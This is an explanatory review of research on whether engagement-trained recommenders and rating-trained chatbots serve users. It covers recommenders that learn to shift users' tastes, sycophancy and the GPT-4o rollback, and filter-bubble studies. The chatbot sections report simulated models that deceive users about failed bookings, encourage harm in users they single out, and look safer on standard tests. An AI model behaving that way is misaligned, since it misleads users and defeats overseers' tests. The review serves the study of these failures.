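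In late 2026, the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would let people turn off features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. The European Parliament and the member states have not yet agreed to it. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* quotes members of Parliament who object to placing an off switch in the settings. The Social Democrats want addictive features to stay off unless a user asks for them.

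Evidence supports their worry that few people would find or use the switch. Only 5 per cent of the people in Allcott and colleagues' first survey already used an app to limit their phone use, but 78 per cent of those whom the researchers guided through setting limits were still using them months later. Similarly, few people switched on Meta's setting for hiding like counts, but many left it on once it was on. If the law requires the switch and hardly anyone uses it, platforms could not fairly cite that as proof that users are happy to keep scrolling.

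## Do recommenders discover preferences or change them?

After a year of watching videos of car-park arguments, the woman with the video app might grow fond of them and bored by bicycles. She would then plan her evenings around the arguments, feel glad the next morning that she had watched them, and not want a time limit. Her log, her survey answers and her considered judgement would all agree, but partly because the app had changed what she wants.

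A company that aims at revealed, stated or reflective preferences assumes that people have those preferences before its system acts. If the system shifts those preferences, users' satisfaction is weaker evidence that it serves them well, because the company may have made them easier to please instead of finding them better videos.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people form many of their preferences as they act. For example, people often come to value an option more after choosing it, mostly when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. Someone who has just joined a video app probably has few firm views about short clips, so the first ones it shows her could strongly influence what she comes to like.

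### Two ways to predict clicks better

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The second can happen because people's interests change or because some people leave. A site full of inflammatory news may win moderate readers over or drive them away, and its remaining readers will be more predictable in either case.

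A recommender can learn to change users' preferences without any engineer intending it. Training adjusts the system towards whatever has scored highly, and the score counts clicks regardless of what caused them. If showing a certain kind of video early leads to more clicks later, a system trained on total clicks may come to show it early. The system has an "incentive" to change users only in the sense that changing them would raise its score.

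Much depends on the *horizon*, which is the length of time the score covers. A *myopic* recommender picks whatever should get the best response now, while a long-horizon recommender picks whatever should lead to the most engagement over many recommendations. Engineers usually build long-horizon recommenders with *reinforcement learning*, in which a system tries out actions and training favours those that lead to the most reward over time.

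*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an imaginary user, Bob. Bob dislikes conspiracy videos and would score the first one at −100. Watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at 100. The running total is −100 after one video, 0 after two and 100 after three, so converting him produces a positive total only if the system optimizes over at least three steps.

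Even a small gain in engagement can be enough to make changing a user's tastes the best plan for a recommender. Carroll and colleagues prove this for a simple setting in which tastes can change once and never change back. If the new tastes yield more engagement per step than the old ones could, changing them is optimal over a long enough horizon. For example, a change that loses 5 clicks at first and then brings in an extra 0.01 clicks a day has made up the loss after 500 days.

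A short horizon is not always safer, though. Clickbait gets a click now but loses the user's trust later, so a short-horizon system keeps recommending it. A system that counts later visits may learn to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

Companies certainly use short-horizon ranking, as in X's published formula, and second-hand reports say that some use long-horizon systems too. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, cite reinforcement-learning work led by YouTube, Meta and others that improved results on real services. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, say that Facebook had begun to integrate such systems. These reports don't establish how much of any feed the systems control today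 or how far ahead they optimize.

### A long horizon by accident

Krueger and colleagues found that a system can act as if it were planning for the long term when its designers meant it to consider only immediate rewards. In one test, a program repeatedly chose between two actions, one of which gave 0.5 more reward immediately but reduced the next reward by 1. A program trained only on immediate rewards should always choose that action, and the basic version did.

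The researchers then added an outer loop, training many copies of the program at once and periodically replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to give up the immediate gain for the later one, even though each was still trained only on immediate rewards.

They also simulated a news service in which users became more interested in whatever type of article appeared at the top. Users returned more often if that article interested them and less often if it didn't. Over 20 trials, adding the outer loop made predictions more accurate, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. In programs less than about 60 per cent accurate, though, the outer loop caused less change than ordinary training.

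To fix this, the researchers kept moving each program to a different copy of its environment so that it couldn't benefit from changes it had caused. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

A/B testing can act as an outer optimization loop around a ranking model that optimizes only for immediate responses, because the company keeps the version that retains users best. If a version wins because it changed its users' tastes, the company will release it without knowing why it won. The effect may be weaker than in the simulation, since engineers usually compare only a few versions at a time.

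### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *user tampering* when a recommender manipulates people's opinions through its suggestions in order to increase long-term engagement. Their formal test imagines a second recommender, trained the same way but in a world where recommendations don't affect what users want later. If the two would ever make different recommendations in the same situation, the real one is exploiting user tampering. The test is broad enough that a recommender would also fail it by showing someone an introduction to chess because she would then enjoy chess videos.

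They trained a recommender on five simulated users, who each received 30 political articles from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. The strongly left-wing user, for instance, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 per cent chance of clicking on any other. Following Bail and colleagues' experiment on Twitter, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make users more likely to click on articles from their own side.

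The recommender learned a three-stage plan. It spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out which side a user was on. It then showed mostly articles from the opposing side in the second quarter and mostly articles from the user's own side in the second half. It treated left-wing and right-wing users symmetrically and gave the centrist what he already liked.

A simplified calculation shows why the opposing articles come early. Showing the strongly left-wing user a right-wing article reduces expected clicks by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If it also raises her chance of clicking on each later left-wing article by 0.02, the gain is 0.5 clicks with 25 articles to go, which exceeds the loss, but only 0.2 with ten to go.

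A much cruder recommender earned about as many clicks by choosing at random for the first ten articles and then sticking with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training repeatedly produced the polarising plan even though a safer one was nearly as good. But it also suggests that a company might lose little by ruling out polarising plans.

### Measuring and penalising a shift

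Carroll and colleagues looked for a way to detect such changes before a company releases a recommender. Their simulated users gradually adopted tastes that suited what they expected the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, so a recommender could gain by moving users towards those tastes.

To judge how much a recommender had changed users' tastes, the researchers needed to know how those tastes would have changed without it. They approximated this with a feed that picked items at random, and called the resulting changes *natural preference shifts*. They then scored users' choices in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed with the random feed.

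| Recommender | Score by tastes at the time | Score by first tastes | Score by natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary long-horizon recommender produced the most engagement, but users would have considered its choices worthless if they had judged them by their initial preferences. The penalised version was trained on all three scores, so it was almost certain to do better on the last two. Its engagement was about 30 per cent lower, a loss that the researchers call slight but that few companies would willingly accept.

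A company can't observe its users' tastes, so the more useful result is that a model could estimate them. The researchers trained one on 7,500 simulated histories of what users were shown and chose. It overestimated the combined score of a long-horizon recommender without the penalty, giving 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, but still correctly ranked that recommender below the one with the penalty.

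All of these experiments used simulated users, and the researchers wrote the rules by which recommendations changed those users' tastes. The experiments show that ordinary training can find and exploit such a rule if one exists, but not that real people's tastes follow one. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

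### Which tastes should count

A company that could perfectly measure every shift in a user's tastes would still have to decide whether to go by the tastes from before the shift or after it. Carroll and colleagues (2024) formalise this problem by treating a person's tastes as part of the situation that the system acts on, so each action can change both what happens next and how the person will judge it. A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by all the tastes the person could come to have.

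Suppose an app can follow one of two policies for ten evenings. Policy A leaves the woman's tastes alone and scores a total of 10 by those tastes. Policy B changes her tastes and scores a total of 15 by her new tastes, but only 4 by her old ones.

| Tastes used to judge | Policy A | Policy B | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 10 | 4 | A |
| Final | 10 | 15 | B |
| Moment to moment, if B changes them after four evenings | 10 | 10.6 | B |
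| Moment to moment, if B changes them after five evenings | 10 | 9.5 | A |

The result of the moment-to-moment rule also depends on how many evenings are counted. Over twenty evenings, policy B would score higher even if the change took nine evenings. Any comparison between 10 and 15 assumes that a point measured by her new tastes is worth as much as a point measured by her old ones, and no amount of data on her choices can establish that.

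Each rule gives bad results in some cases. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the company first learns his tastes, a recommender that follows those initial tastes will keep him one, and draw him back if he starts to have doubts. Learning his tastes again later wouldn't help, because he would ask for more of the same. Following initial tastes doesn't even guarantee that they stay the same. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his initial tastes would push him into poetry and keep him there.

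Judging a system by a person's final tastes rewards any change that makes the person easier to please. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the assistant soothes her worries about her health instead, she may end up eating badly and being truly satisfied. They liken this rule to the usual training of chatbots, in which people judge answers after reading them. The moment-to-moment rule is closest to long-horizon recommenders, and it is the one that leads the system to convert Bob.

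We can't tell which policy is right from the scores alone. Most people would probably prefer policy A if B replaces the woman's interest in bicycles with a craving for arguments, but many would prefer B if it helps her get over a dislike of opera, even though the scores could be identical in both cases.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules. The most cautious allows a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing by every set of tastes the user could come to have. If doing nothing scored 5 by the woman's old tastes, this rule would exclude policy B. It would also exclude policy A if A scored lower than doing nothing by the tastes she would have acquired under B. Carroll and colleagues find that every rule either allows influence that people may object to or is so cautious that the system often can't act.

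### When a change of taste is learning

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox that cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. The fox has formed an adaptive preference without noticing. Similarly, a woman whose feed offers little except arguments may decide she never cared for lessons.

Elster contrasts such preferences with those that people acquire through experience. Restoring the missing options is one way to tell them apart. If lessons return to the feed and she goes back to them, she had probably adapted to their absence. If she has tried plenty of both and still prefers arguments, she may have learned something about her tastes.

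Asking her in advance which changes she would welcome has limits too. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul writes about experiences, such as having a child, that people cannot properly imagine beforehand and that change what they care about. A person can't decide whether to become a parent just by working out how much she would enjoy it, because she doesn't know what it is like or what she will then value. Paul suggests that she can still ask whether she wants to discover that life and the preferences that come with it.

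Videos rarely change people as much as having a child does, but a first opera or game of chess can also change what someone likes, on a smaller scale. A recommender that avoided every preference shift would deprive its users of these discoveries.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran therefore propose governing how preferences change instead of trying to keep them fixed. A system would pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being within five constraints. It should avoid setting her immediate wants against her deeper values, and she should endorse the result when she looks back. It should keep its influence on her preferences within a budget and avoid making her factual beliefs less accurate. When it is uncertain what she wants, it should keep her options open.

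The influence budget compares her expected preferences at each step with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, for a teaching app, a human tutor. The gaps must add up to no more than a fixed total, and no single gap may exceed a set limit. Suppose she would pick arguments 10 per cent of the time under the baseline when offered a free choice. With the app, the figure rises to 12, 14, 16 and 18 per cent over four weeks. The gaps are 2, 4, 6 and 8 points. They add up to 12 after three weeks and 20 after four, so the app would exceed a budget of 15 in the fourth week.

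This formula has some odd consequences. A lasting love of chess would use up part of the budget every week, even if the app had introduced her to the game only once. Because the formula compares expected preferences, a feed that was equally likely to push her far to the left or far to the right might use none of the budget. The requirement that she endorse the result has the same weakness as judging by final tastes, because a system could meet it by changing her. It therefore needs the budget as a check.

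The proposal is conceptual. Kanwal and Tran report no experiments and leave open how to measure preferences, which baseline to use and how large the budget should be.

### What field evidence would show a lasting shift

To find out whether a real feed changes tastes, researchers would need to separate what people want from what the feed shows them. Suppose they randomly assign users to two feeds for two months. Out of every 100 videos, one feed shows 60 videos of arguments and the other shows 20, and both groups click on 10 per cent of the arguments they see. The first group clicks on three times as many arguments, but only because it sees three times as many.

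Researchers can test whether tastes have changed by giving both groups the same feed again. If each group now sees 40 arguments and clicks on four, their tastes are still alike. If the first group clicks on six and the second on four, the earlier feed has probably changed what people want. Researchers would then have to repeat the comparison months later, because the difference might be a habit that fades. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, the reduction in phone use began to fade once the payments stopped.

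Researchers would also have to rule out two other explanations. People who dislike arguments may have left the first group, so researchers would have to track everyone they assigned, including those who quit the app. People may also have followed new accounts during the trial, which would keep their feeds different after it ended. This may help to explain the lasting effects of an experiment on X's feed. Researchers could avoid this problem by offering everyone the same videos outside the app.

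Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which changing the feed altered the emotions people expressed. This is evidence that a feed can influence people while they are using it, but not that it changed what they wanted afterwards.

Even a shift that lasted for years could reflect something the woman had learned about herself. To find out, researchers could have her use each feed for several weeks, show her what she had earlier said she hoped to watch, and then let her choose between the feeds.

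## Do chatbots trained on people's ratings serve their interests?

Suppose the woman with the video app loses track of time watching clips and misses a friend's birthday dinner. The friend is hurt, and the woman asks a chatbot whether her friend is overreacting. A feed would have to guess from her clicks what she wants, but she can tell a chatbot that she wants to keep the friendship and would like to hear if she is in the wrong. This is the best reason to hope that chatbots will serve people better than feeds do. The people whose ratings train chatbots also give explicit judgements, and they read each answer before judging it.

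Some early evidence suggests that stating a goal in words helps. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had the reward model that Anthropic had used to train its chatbot Claude 2 pick the best of several answers. When they inserted a user message asking for truthful answers before each conversation, the reward model picked less sycophantic answers than it did without the message.

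However, a chatbot follows such requests only as well as its training has taught it to, and that training relies partly on ratings.

### How a small preference for flattery grows

One answer might tell the woman that she needed the rest and a good friend would understand, while another might tell her to apologise. She may rate the first higher because it is a relief to read, but she can't yet know whether she will still have the friend in a month.

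Suppose raters choose the flattering one of two answers 55 per cent of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model scores it about 0.2 higher. Suppose also that the starting model gives each answer half the time, and that training maximises the average score minus k times a standard penalty for moving away from that model. The odds of the flattering answer then become exp(0.2/k).

| Strength of penalty (k) | How often the chatbot flatters |
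|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

If raters chose the flattering answer only 45 per cent of the time, the same training would nearly eliminate it at the weakest penalty. The result therefore depends heavily on whether raters tend to prefer the flattering answer, which may vary with the kind of conversation.

Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreeing with the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers. As Anthropic trained Claude 2 to score higher on its reward model, the chatbot gave more biased feedback on users' work and repeated more of their mistakes. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of several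 answers from an earlier model, some kinds of sycophancy declined. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before it was trained with the reward model, so reward models can't be the only cause.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with someone who is right isn't sycophantic. In work done at Meta, they graded the answers in three datasets of human comparisons by how much each agreed with the user. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable answer about 59 per cent of the time in two datasets and 52 per cent in the third. This preference was often strongest when the user's view had merit.

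The woman's question belongs to a more worrying category, in which users make unjustified claims about morality or relationships. In Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote between two answers, the preferred answer to such claims was the more agreeable one 23 percentage points more often than it was the less agreeable one. In Community Alignment, which collected judgements from people in five countries to study differences in values, the preferred answer was the less agreeable one slightly more often, by 2 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people judge differently depending on how they are asked. If so, a company could reduce the pressure towards flattery by changing how it collects ratings. The researchers did not test this by training models on the different datasets.

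### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted combination of reward signals, much as a feed ranks posts by a weighted sum of predictions. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed how the model used memory and recent data. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the new signal and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. This is suggestive evidence that training on thumbs-up ratings can increase sycophancy, but it doesn't isolate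 their effect because several things changed at once.

It is clearer why the company's tests missed the problem. The update did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response, and later called this "the wrong call". An A/B test that measures whether people like a chatbot can't detect flattery, because flattery makes people like the chatbot more.

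In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In a later statement, it said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its expert testers, and block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests looked good. Neither statement includes figures that would let an outsider judge how much the update increased sycophancy.

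### A minority who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what training on thumbs-up ratings could do in the worst case. They had language models play users who talked to a chatbot and rated its replies, then trained the chatbot on the ratings and repeated the process.

In one experiment, only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from clues about their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36 per cent chance of including none of the users it treated this way. Standard tests for sycophancy showed no difference between the chatbot before and after training.

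In another experiment, the chatbot tried to book tickets but the booking system failed. Simulated users disliked hearing about errors and couldn't see what had happened, so the chatbot learned to tell them the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk people out of making them. In the experiments where the researchers mixed in large amounts of safety training, it did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but sometimes made the chatbot look safer on standard tests.

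These users were simulated, and the researchers decided which of them would reward harmful replies. Like the simulations of recommenders that change people's tastes, the experiments show what a system can learn in training if such users exist, not how common such users are. They also suggest a reason to be more careful with users' ratings than with those of paid raters. A chatbot usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only what pleases raters on average. But a user reveals a lot about herself in conversation, so the chatbot can learn what pleases people like her.

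### What flattering advice does to people

The Decoder describes a case in which someone asked whether it was all right to leave rubbish hanging from a tree in a park with no bins. The most popular reply on Reddit said that visitors to such parks are supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up and blamed the park.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2025) reports two experiments on how sycophantic answers affect people. In one, 804 people imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with Reddit. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives for eight rounds with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

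The table shows how the average answers of people who received the sycophantic version differed from those of people who received the critical one.

| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
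| Trust in the AI's moral character | +6% | +9% |
| Willingness to use it again | +13% | +13% |

For people's own conflicts, these differences are about one point on a seven-point scale for being in the right and half a point for willingness to repair the relationship. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusions in the version of the study published in *Science*, which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total.

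The last four rows matter most for training on ratings. People preferred the sycophantic chatbot, even though it left them less willing to make up with someone, so a company that trained on their ratings, or judged chatbots by how many people came back, would favour it. Participants also called it objective about as often as the critical one, so many of them may not have noticed the flattery. The sycophantic replies mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be one reason people became less willing to make up.

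The experiments probably overstate the harm of ordinary flattery, though. In the live experiment, the comparison chatbot had instructions to treat people's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". This harshness may explain some of the difference, and a comparison with a neutral chatbot would show how much. The researchers also chose ambiguous kinds of conflict for the live experiment, so some participants may have been in the right. And they measured people's intentions immediately afterwards, but didn't check whether anybody later apologised or used the chatbot again.

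### How often models flatter

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 models in 2025, including GPT-5, and report in *Science* that the models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. In one part of the study, the models sided with the writer in 51 per cent of 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other users had judged to be in the wrong. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models could say only whether the writer was in the wrong, and tossing a coin would have produced about the same figure. To tell flattery from poor judgement, one would also need to know how often the models blamed writers whom Reddit had cleared.

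Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, including some released in 2026, on about 3,300 messages designed to get a chatbot to agree when it shouldn't. The models did so between 0.2 and 48 per cent of the time, with several of Anthropic's Claude models near the bottom of that range. These rates don't describe everyday use, because most people don't write messages designed to bring out flattery. But the wide range shows that developers can produce useful chatbots that rarely flatter, even in response to such messages.

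The results also support the hopeful case. When the user seemed open to disagreement, the models agreed inappropriately 14 per cent of the time on average, compared with 34 per cent when the user seemed closed to it. The woman's request to hear if she is in the wrong could therefore help her, although the people who most need correction may be the least likely to ask for it.

### Other signals to train on

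A company could ask the woman to rate the advice a month later, when she knows how things turned out with her friend. This is the simplest way to act on OpenAI's promise about long-term satisfaction. A delayed rating corrects for consequences she couldn't foresee, but not for beliefs the chatbot has changed. If the flattery convinced her that she was in the right, she may lose the friendship, blame her friend for it and still think the advice was good.

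The company could instead ask about outcomes, such as whether she apologised and whether the two are still speaking. Anderson and colleagues, who want providers to offer a mode trained for users' well-being, give the example of someone who keeps asking a chatbot why a love interest hasn't replied. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer the first time. Repeated for weeks, it can keep the person from facing the truth, though each answer might earn a good rating. Comparing the outcomes of whole series of conversations could reveal this. The data would be noisy, because friendships and romances also end for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

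A company can apply written principles without waiting for outcomes. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, already included a principle against sycophancy, but the principle had no effect on the release because nobody was testing for sycophancy. Developers can also have a language model score answers against a written principle during training, in which case the wording of the principle matters a great deal.

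Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring guides for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The guide for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views", and the one for social harmony favoured avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong. The researchers trained a small model on each of 20 such guides, and on each of 20 others that favoured the opposite values. The models trained on the first set agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent for the second. The difference is small, and the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it. With 20 values chosen at random, the effect went in either direction. Still, a company that replaces ratings with kind-sounding principles could end up training its chatbot to flatter.

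The broadest option is to measure well-being itself. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and others in which people readily followed an AI system's personal advice but were no better off for it. Ratings of each answer might not have revealed this. Surveys of people's lives are a poor signal for training single answers because of the credit-assignment problem. They are more useful for choosing between two versions of a chatbot, because a company could run an A/B test and survey both groups some months later.

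Developers can combine these signals, using principles to guide each answer and later outcomes to check whether the principles were good. Immediate ratings are still useful for questions whose answers people can check on the spot, such as whether a piece of code runs.

### Is it paternalistic to overrule a rating?

If the woman gives the comforting answer a thumbs-up, a company that trains its chatbot to tell her to apologise may seem to claim that it knows better than she does. She may have wanted comfort rather than advice, and she had every right to it. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when ChatGPT was too affirming and again when it became cold.

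The objection is strong when a system hides information from people or steers them for their own good. Williams and colleagues found an example of this when they had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before it replied. It nearly always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being, sometimes while describing how to manipulate the user. They warn that this reasoning may not reflect how the model produced its answer, but an appeal to well-being clearly doesn't protect users by itself.

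The objection is much weaker against honest disagreement. If a chatbot tells the woman that she owes her friend an apology, she can ignore it, argue with it or ask another chatbot, so she gets the opinion she asked for without losing any freedom. The chatbot can also comfort her without agreeing with her, by acknowledging that she was exhausted but not telling her that she did nothing wrong.

A user's thumbs-up also affects how the chatbot will treat other people, because the company uses it to train a model that millions share. A company that gives the rating less weight therefore isn't overriding a decision about the user's own life. If the user asks about a friend, the friend also has an interest in the answer, but nobody asks the friend to rate it.

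### Personalised chatbots and information cocoons

A company could adapt its chatbot to each user instead of imposing one standard on everyone. In *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) note that a small group of paid raters, often fewer than 100 people, has usually set that standard. They argue that a personalised chatbot could respect different cultures and beliefs, and give users more control over how it behaves.

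Kirk and colleagues also fear that personalised chatbots could reinforce people's biases, narrow the information they receive and divide societies into echo chambers. A feed can show a person only what somebody has already made, whereas a chatbot can write a new answer to suit her. If the woman and her friend each described the quarrel to a personalised chatbot, they might come away with different accounts of it, each more certain that the other was to blame. But Kirk and colleagues base these fears on theory and comparisons with social media, and don't estimate how likely the harms are.

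One step in this argument has experimental support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues put a one-paragraph description of the user before each of their test messages. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21 points for GPT-4o Mini. A description of somebody else made little difference, so the models seem to have responded to who the user was. The effect shrank when a long conversation came between the description and the message. The researchers invented the users and wrote each message to suit its user, so the effect could be smaller with the incomplete memories that real chatbots keep. OpenAI said in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a general increase.

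Agreement alone doesn't create an information cocoon or fragment a society, and none of these experiments followed real users of personalised chatbots long enough to find out whether either happens. Personalisation could have the opposite effect. A chatbot that knows the woman's opinions is well placed to find the best argument against them, and she only has to ask. To learn which effect is larger, researchers could randomly switch the chatbot's memory on or off for several months and compare what people read, what they believe and how well they can explain the other side's view.

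## Do recommendation algorithms narrow and divide what people see?

There are three separate claims about personalisation: that it narrows what each person sees, that it makes what different people see less alike, and that it does harm. Few studies test more than one of them. An experiment that finds no change in people's opinions, for example, doesn't show that their feeds were varied.

Researchers have used four designs, and each leaves something out.

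| Design | What researchers do | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Observed exposure | Record what real users could have seen, did see and clicked on | What the same users would have seen without the algorithm |
| Automated accounts | Have programs watch chosen videos, then log what the platform recommends | How real people choose, or whether the videos change their minds |
| Randomised feeds | Assign real users to different feeds and compare them | What years of earlier use had already done |
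| Simulation | Model both the users and the recommender, then run the loop many times | Whether real people behave like the model |

### Does each person's information narrow?

*Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (2015), an early large study by Facebook researchers Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, examined how 10.1 million American users interacted with news shared on the site. Of the hard news that users' friends shared, 29.5 per cent cut across political lines. The figure was 28.9 per cent for the hard news that users saw in their feeds and 24.9 per cent for what they clicked on. Ranking therefore reduced the share by 0.6 percentage points, and users' own clicks reduced it by a further 4.0.

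These figures probably understate the algorithm's role, because people tend to click on whatever the algorithm places near the top. The study also covered only the small minority of users who stated a political leaning on their profiles.

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) uses 2020 data on all active adult users in the United States. The median user got 50.4 per cent of their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7 per cent from those with the opposing leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources, and slightly more than a fifth got less than a quarter. Politics and news each made up only about 7 per cent of what the median user saw, so most of the content from like-minded sources was about neither.

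A typical Facebook feed thus leaned toward one side but still included content from the other. But a fifth of users is more than 40 million people. These figures also don't show whether the algorithm or the users' choice of friends caused the lean.

Researchers have to remove the algorithm to isolate its effect. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 American election. These users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less content with uncivil language and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with mixed audiences.

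Solomon Messing, one of Bakshy's co-authors, points out in *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* that ranking *reduced* the amount of political content people saw from like-minded sources, according to the same experiment's supplementary material. Both results can be true because the chronological feed contained more politics overall. Pariser's prediction that people would see a wider range without the algorithm is at best half right in this experiment.

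*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison on X. Some participants installed a browser extension that captured the first 100 posts in both their "For You" feed and their chronological feed, which allowed a comparison of the two feeds for the same person. Among the political posts in Democrats' feeds, 9.3 per cent were conservative under the algorithm and 5.4 per cent in chronological order. For Republicans and independents, the figures were 54.2 and 52.4 per cent. The algorithm made the political posts in Democrats' feeds slightly more mixed, but it also showed both groups more posts from activists on their own side.

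X's algorithm changed the mix of entertainment and news more than it changed the political balance. Entertainment accounts supplied 42 per cent of posts in the chronological feed and 52 per cent in the algorithmic one, while the share from news organisations fell from 27 to 11 per cent. Someone who depends on X for news could lose more from seeing fewer news posts than from the political tilt.

### Audits of YouTube and TikTok

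Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) studied YouTube using *counterfactual bots*. One automated account replays the videos that a real person watched, while others start with the same history and then choose among the recommendations by a fixed rule. The difference in what they watch estimates the effect of the person's own choices. On average, accounts that only followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real people had, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of partisan videos. According to *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), Hosseinmardi's team also found that YouTube's recommendations quickly stop reflecting an extremist history once an account switches to moderate videos.

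Other audits of YouTube disagree. Liu, Hu and colleagues describe one by Haroon and others, who used 100,000 automated accounts and argued that YouTube directed right-wing users to extreme content. Brown and others had real users log in and click on recommendations in positions fixed beforehand, and the recommended videos leaned to the centre-right whatever the user's politics. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, which used 360 automated accounts, reports the opposite lean. These results are hard to compare because the teams used different starting points and different measures of a video's politics. The counterfactual bots deserve more weight on the question of narrowing, because they compare what the algorithm recommends with what the same person chose.

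TikTok is a useful test because its users choose little of what they see. For *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026) created new automated accounts every week for 27 weeks and completed 323 runs. Each partisan account watched up to 400 videos favouring one party on the first day, then whatever the "For You" feed served for the next six days. Neutral accounts skipped the first day.

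After one day of viewing, TikTok accounts trained on Republican or Democratic videos received more content from their own side than neutral accounts did. Republican accounts received about 11.5 per cent more content from their own side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts received about 7.5 per cent more content from the opposing side than Republican accounts did, and most of it attacked Democrats. Likes, views and follower counts didn't explain the difference, but the researchers could not tell whether it came from TikTok's rules, the supply of videos or something else. They could classify only the recommendations that had transcripts, which were about a quarter of the total.

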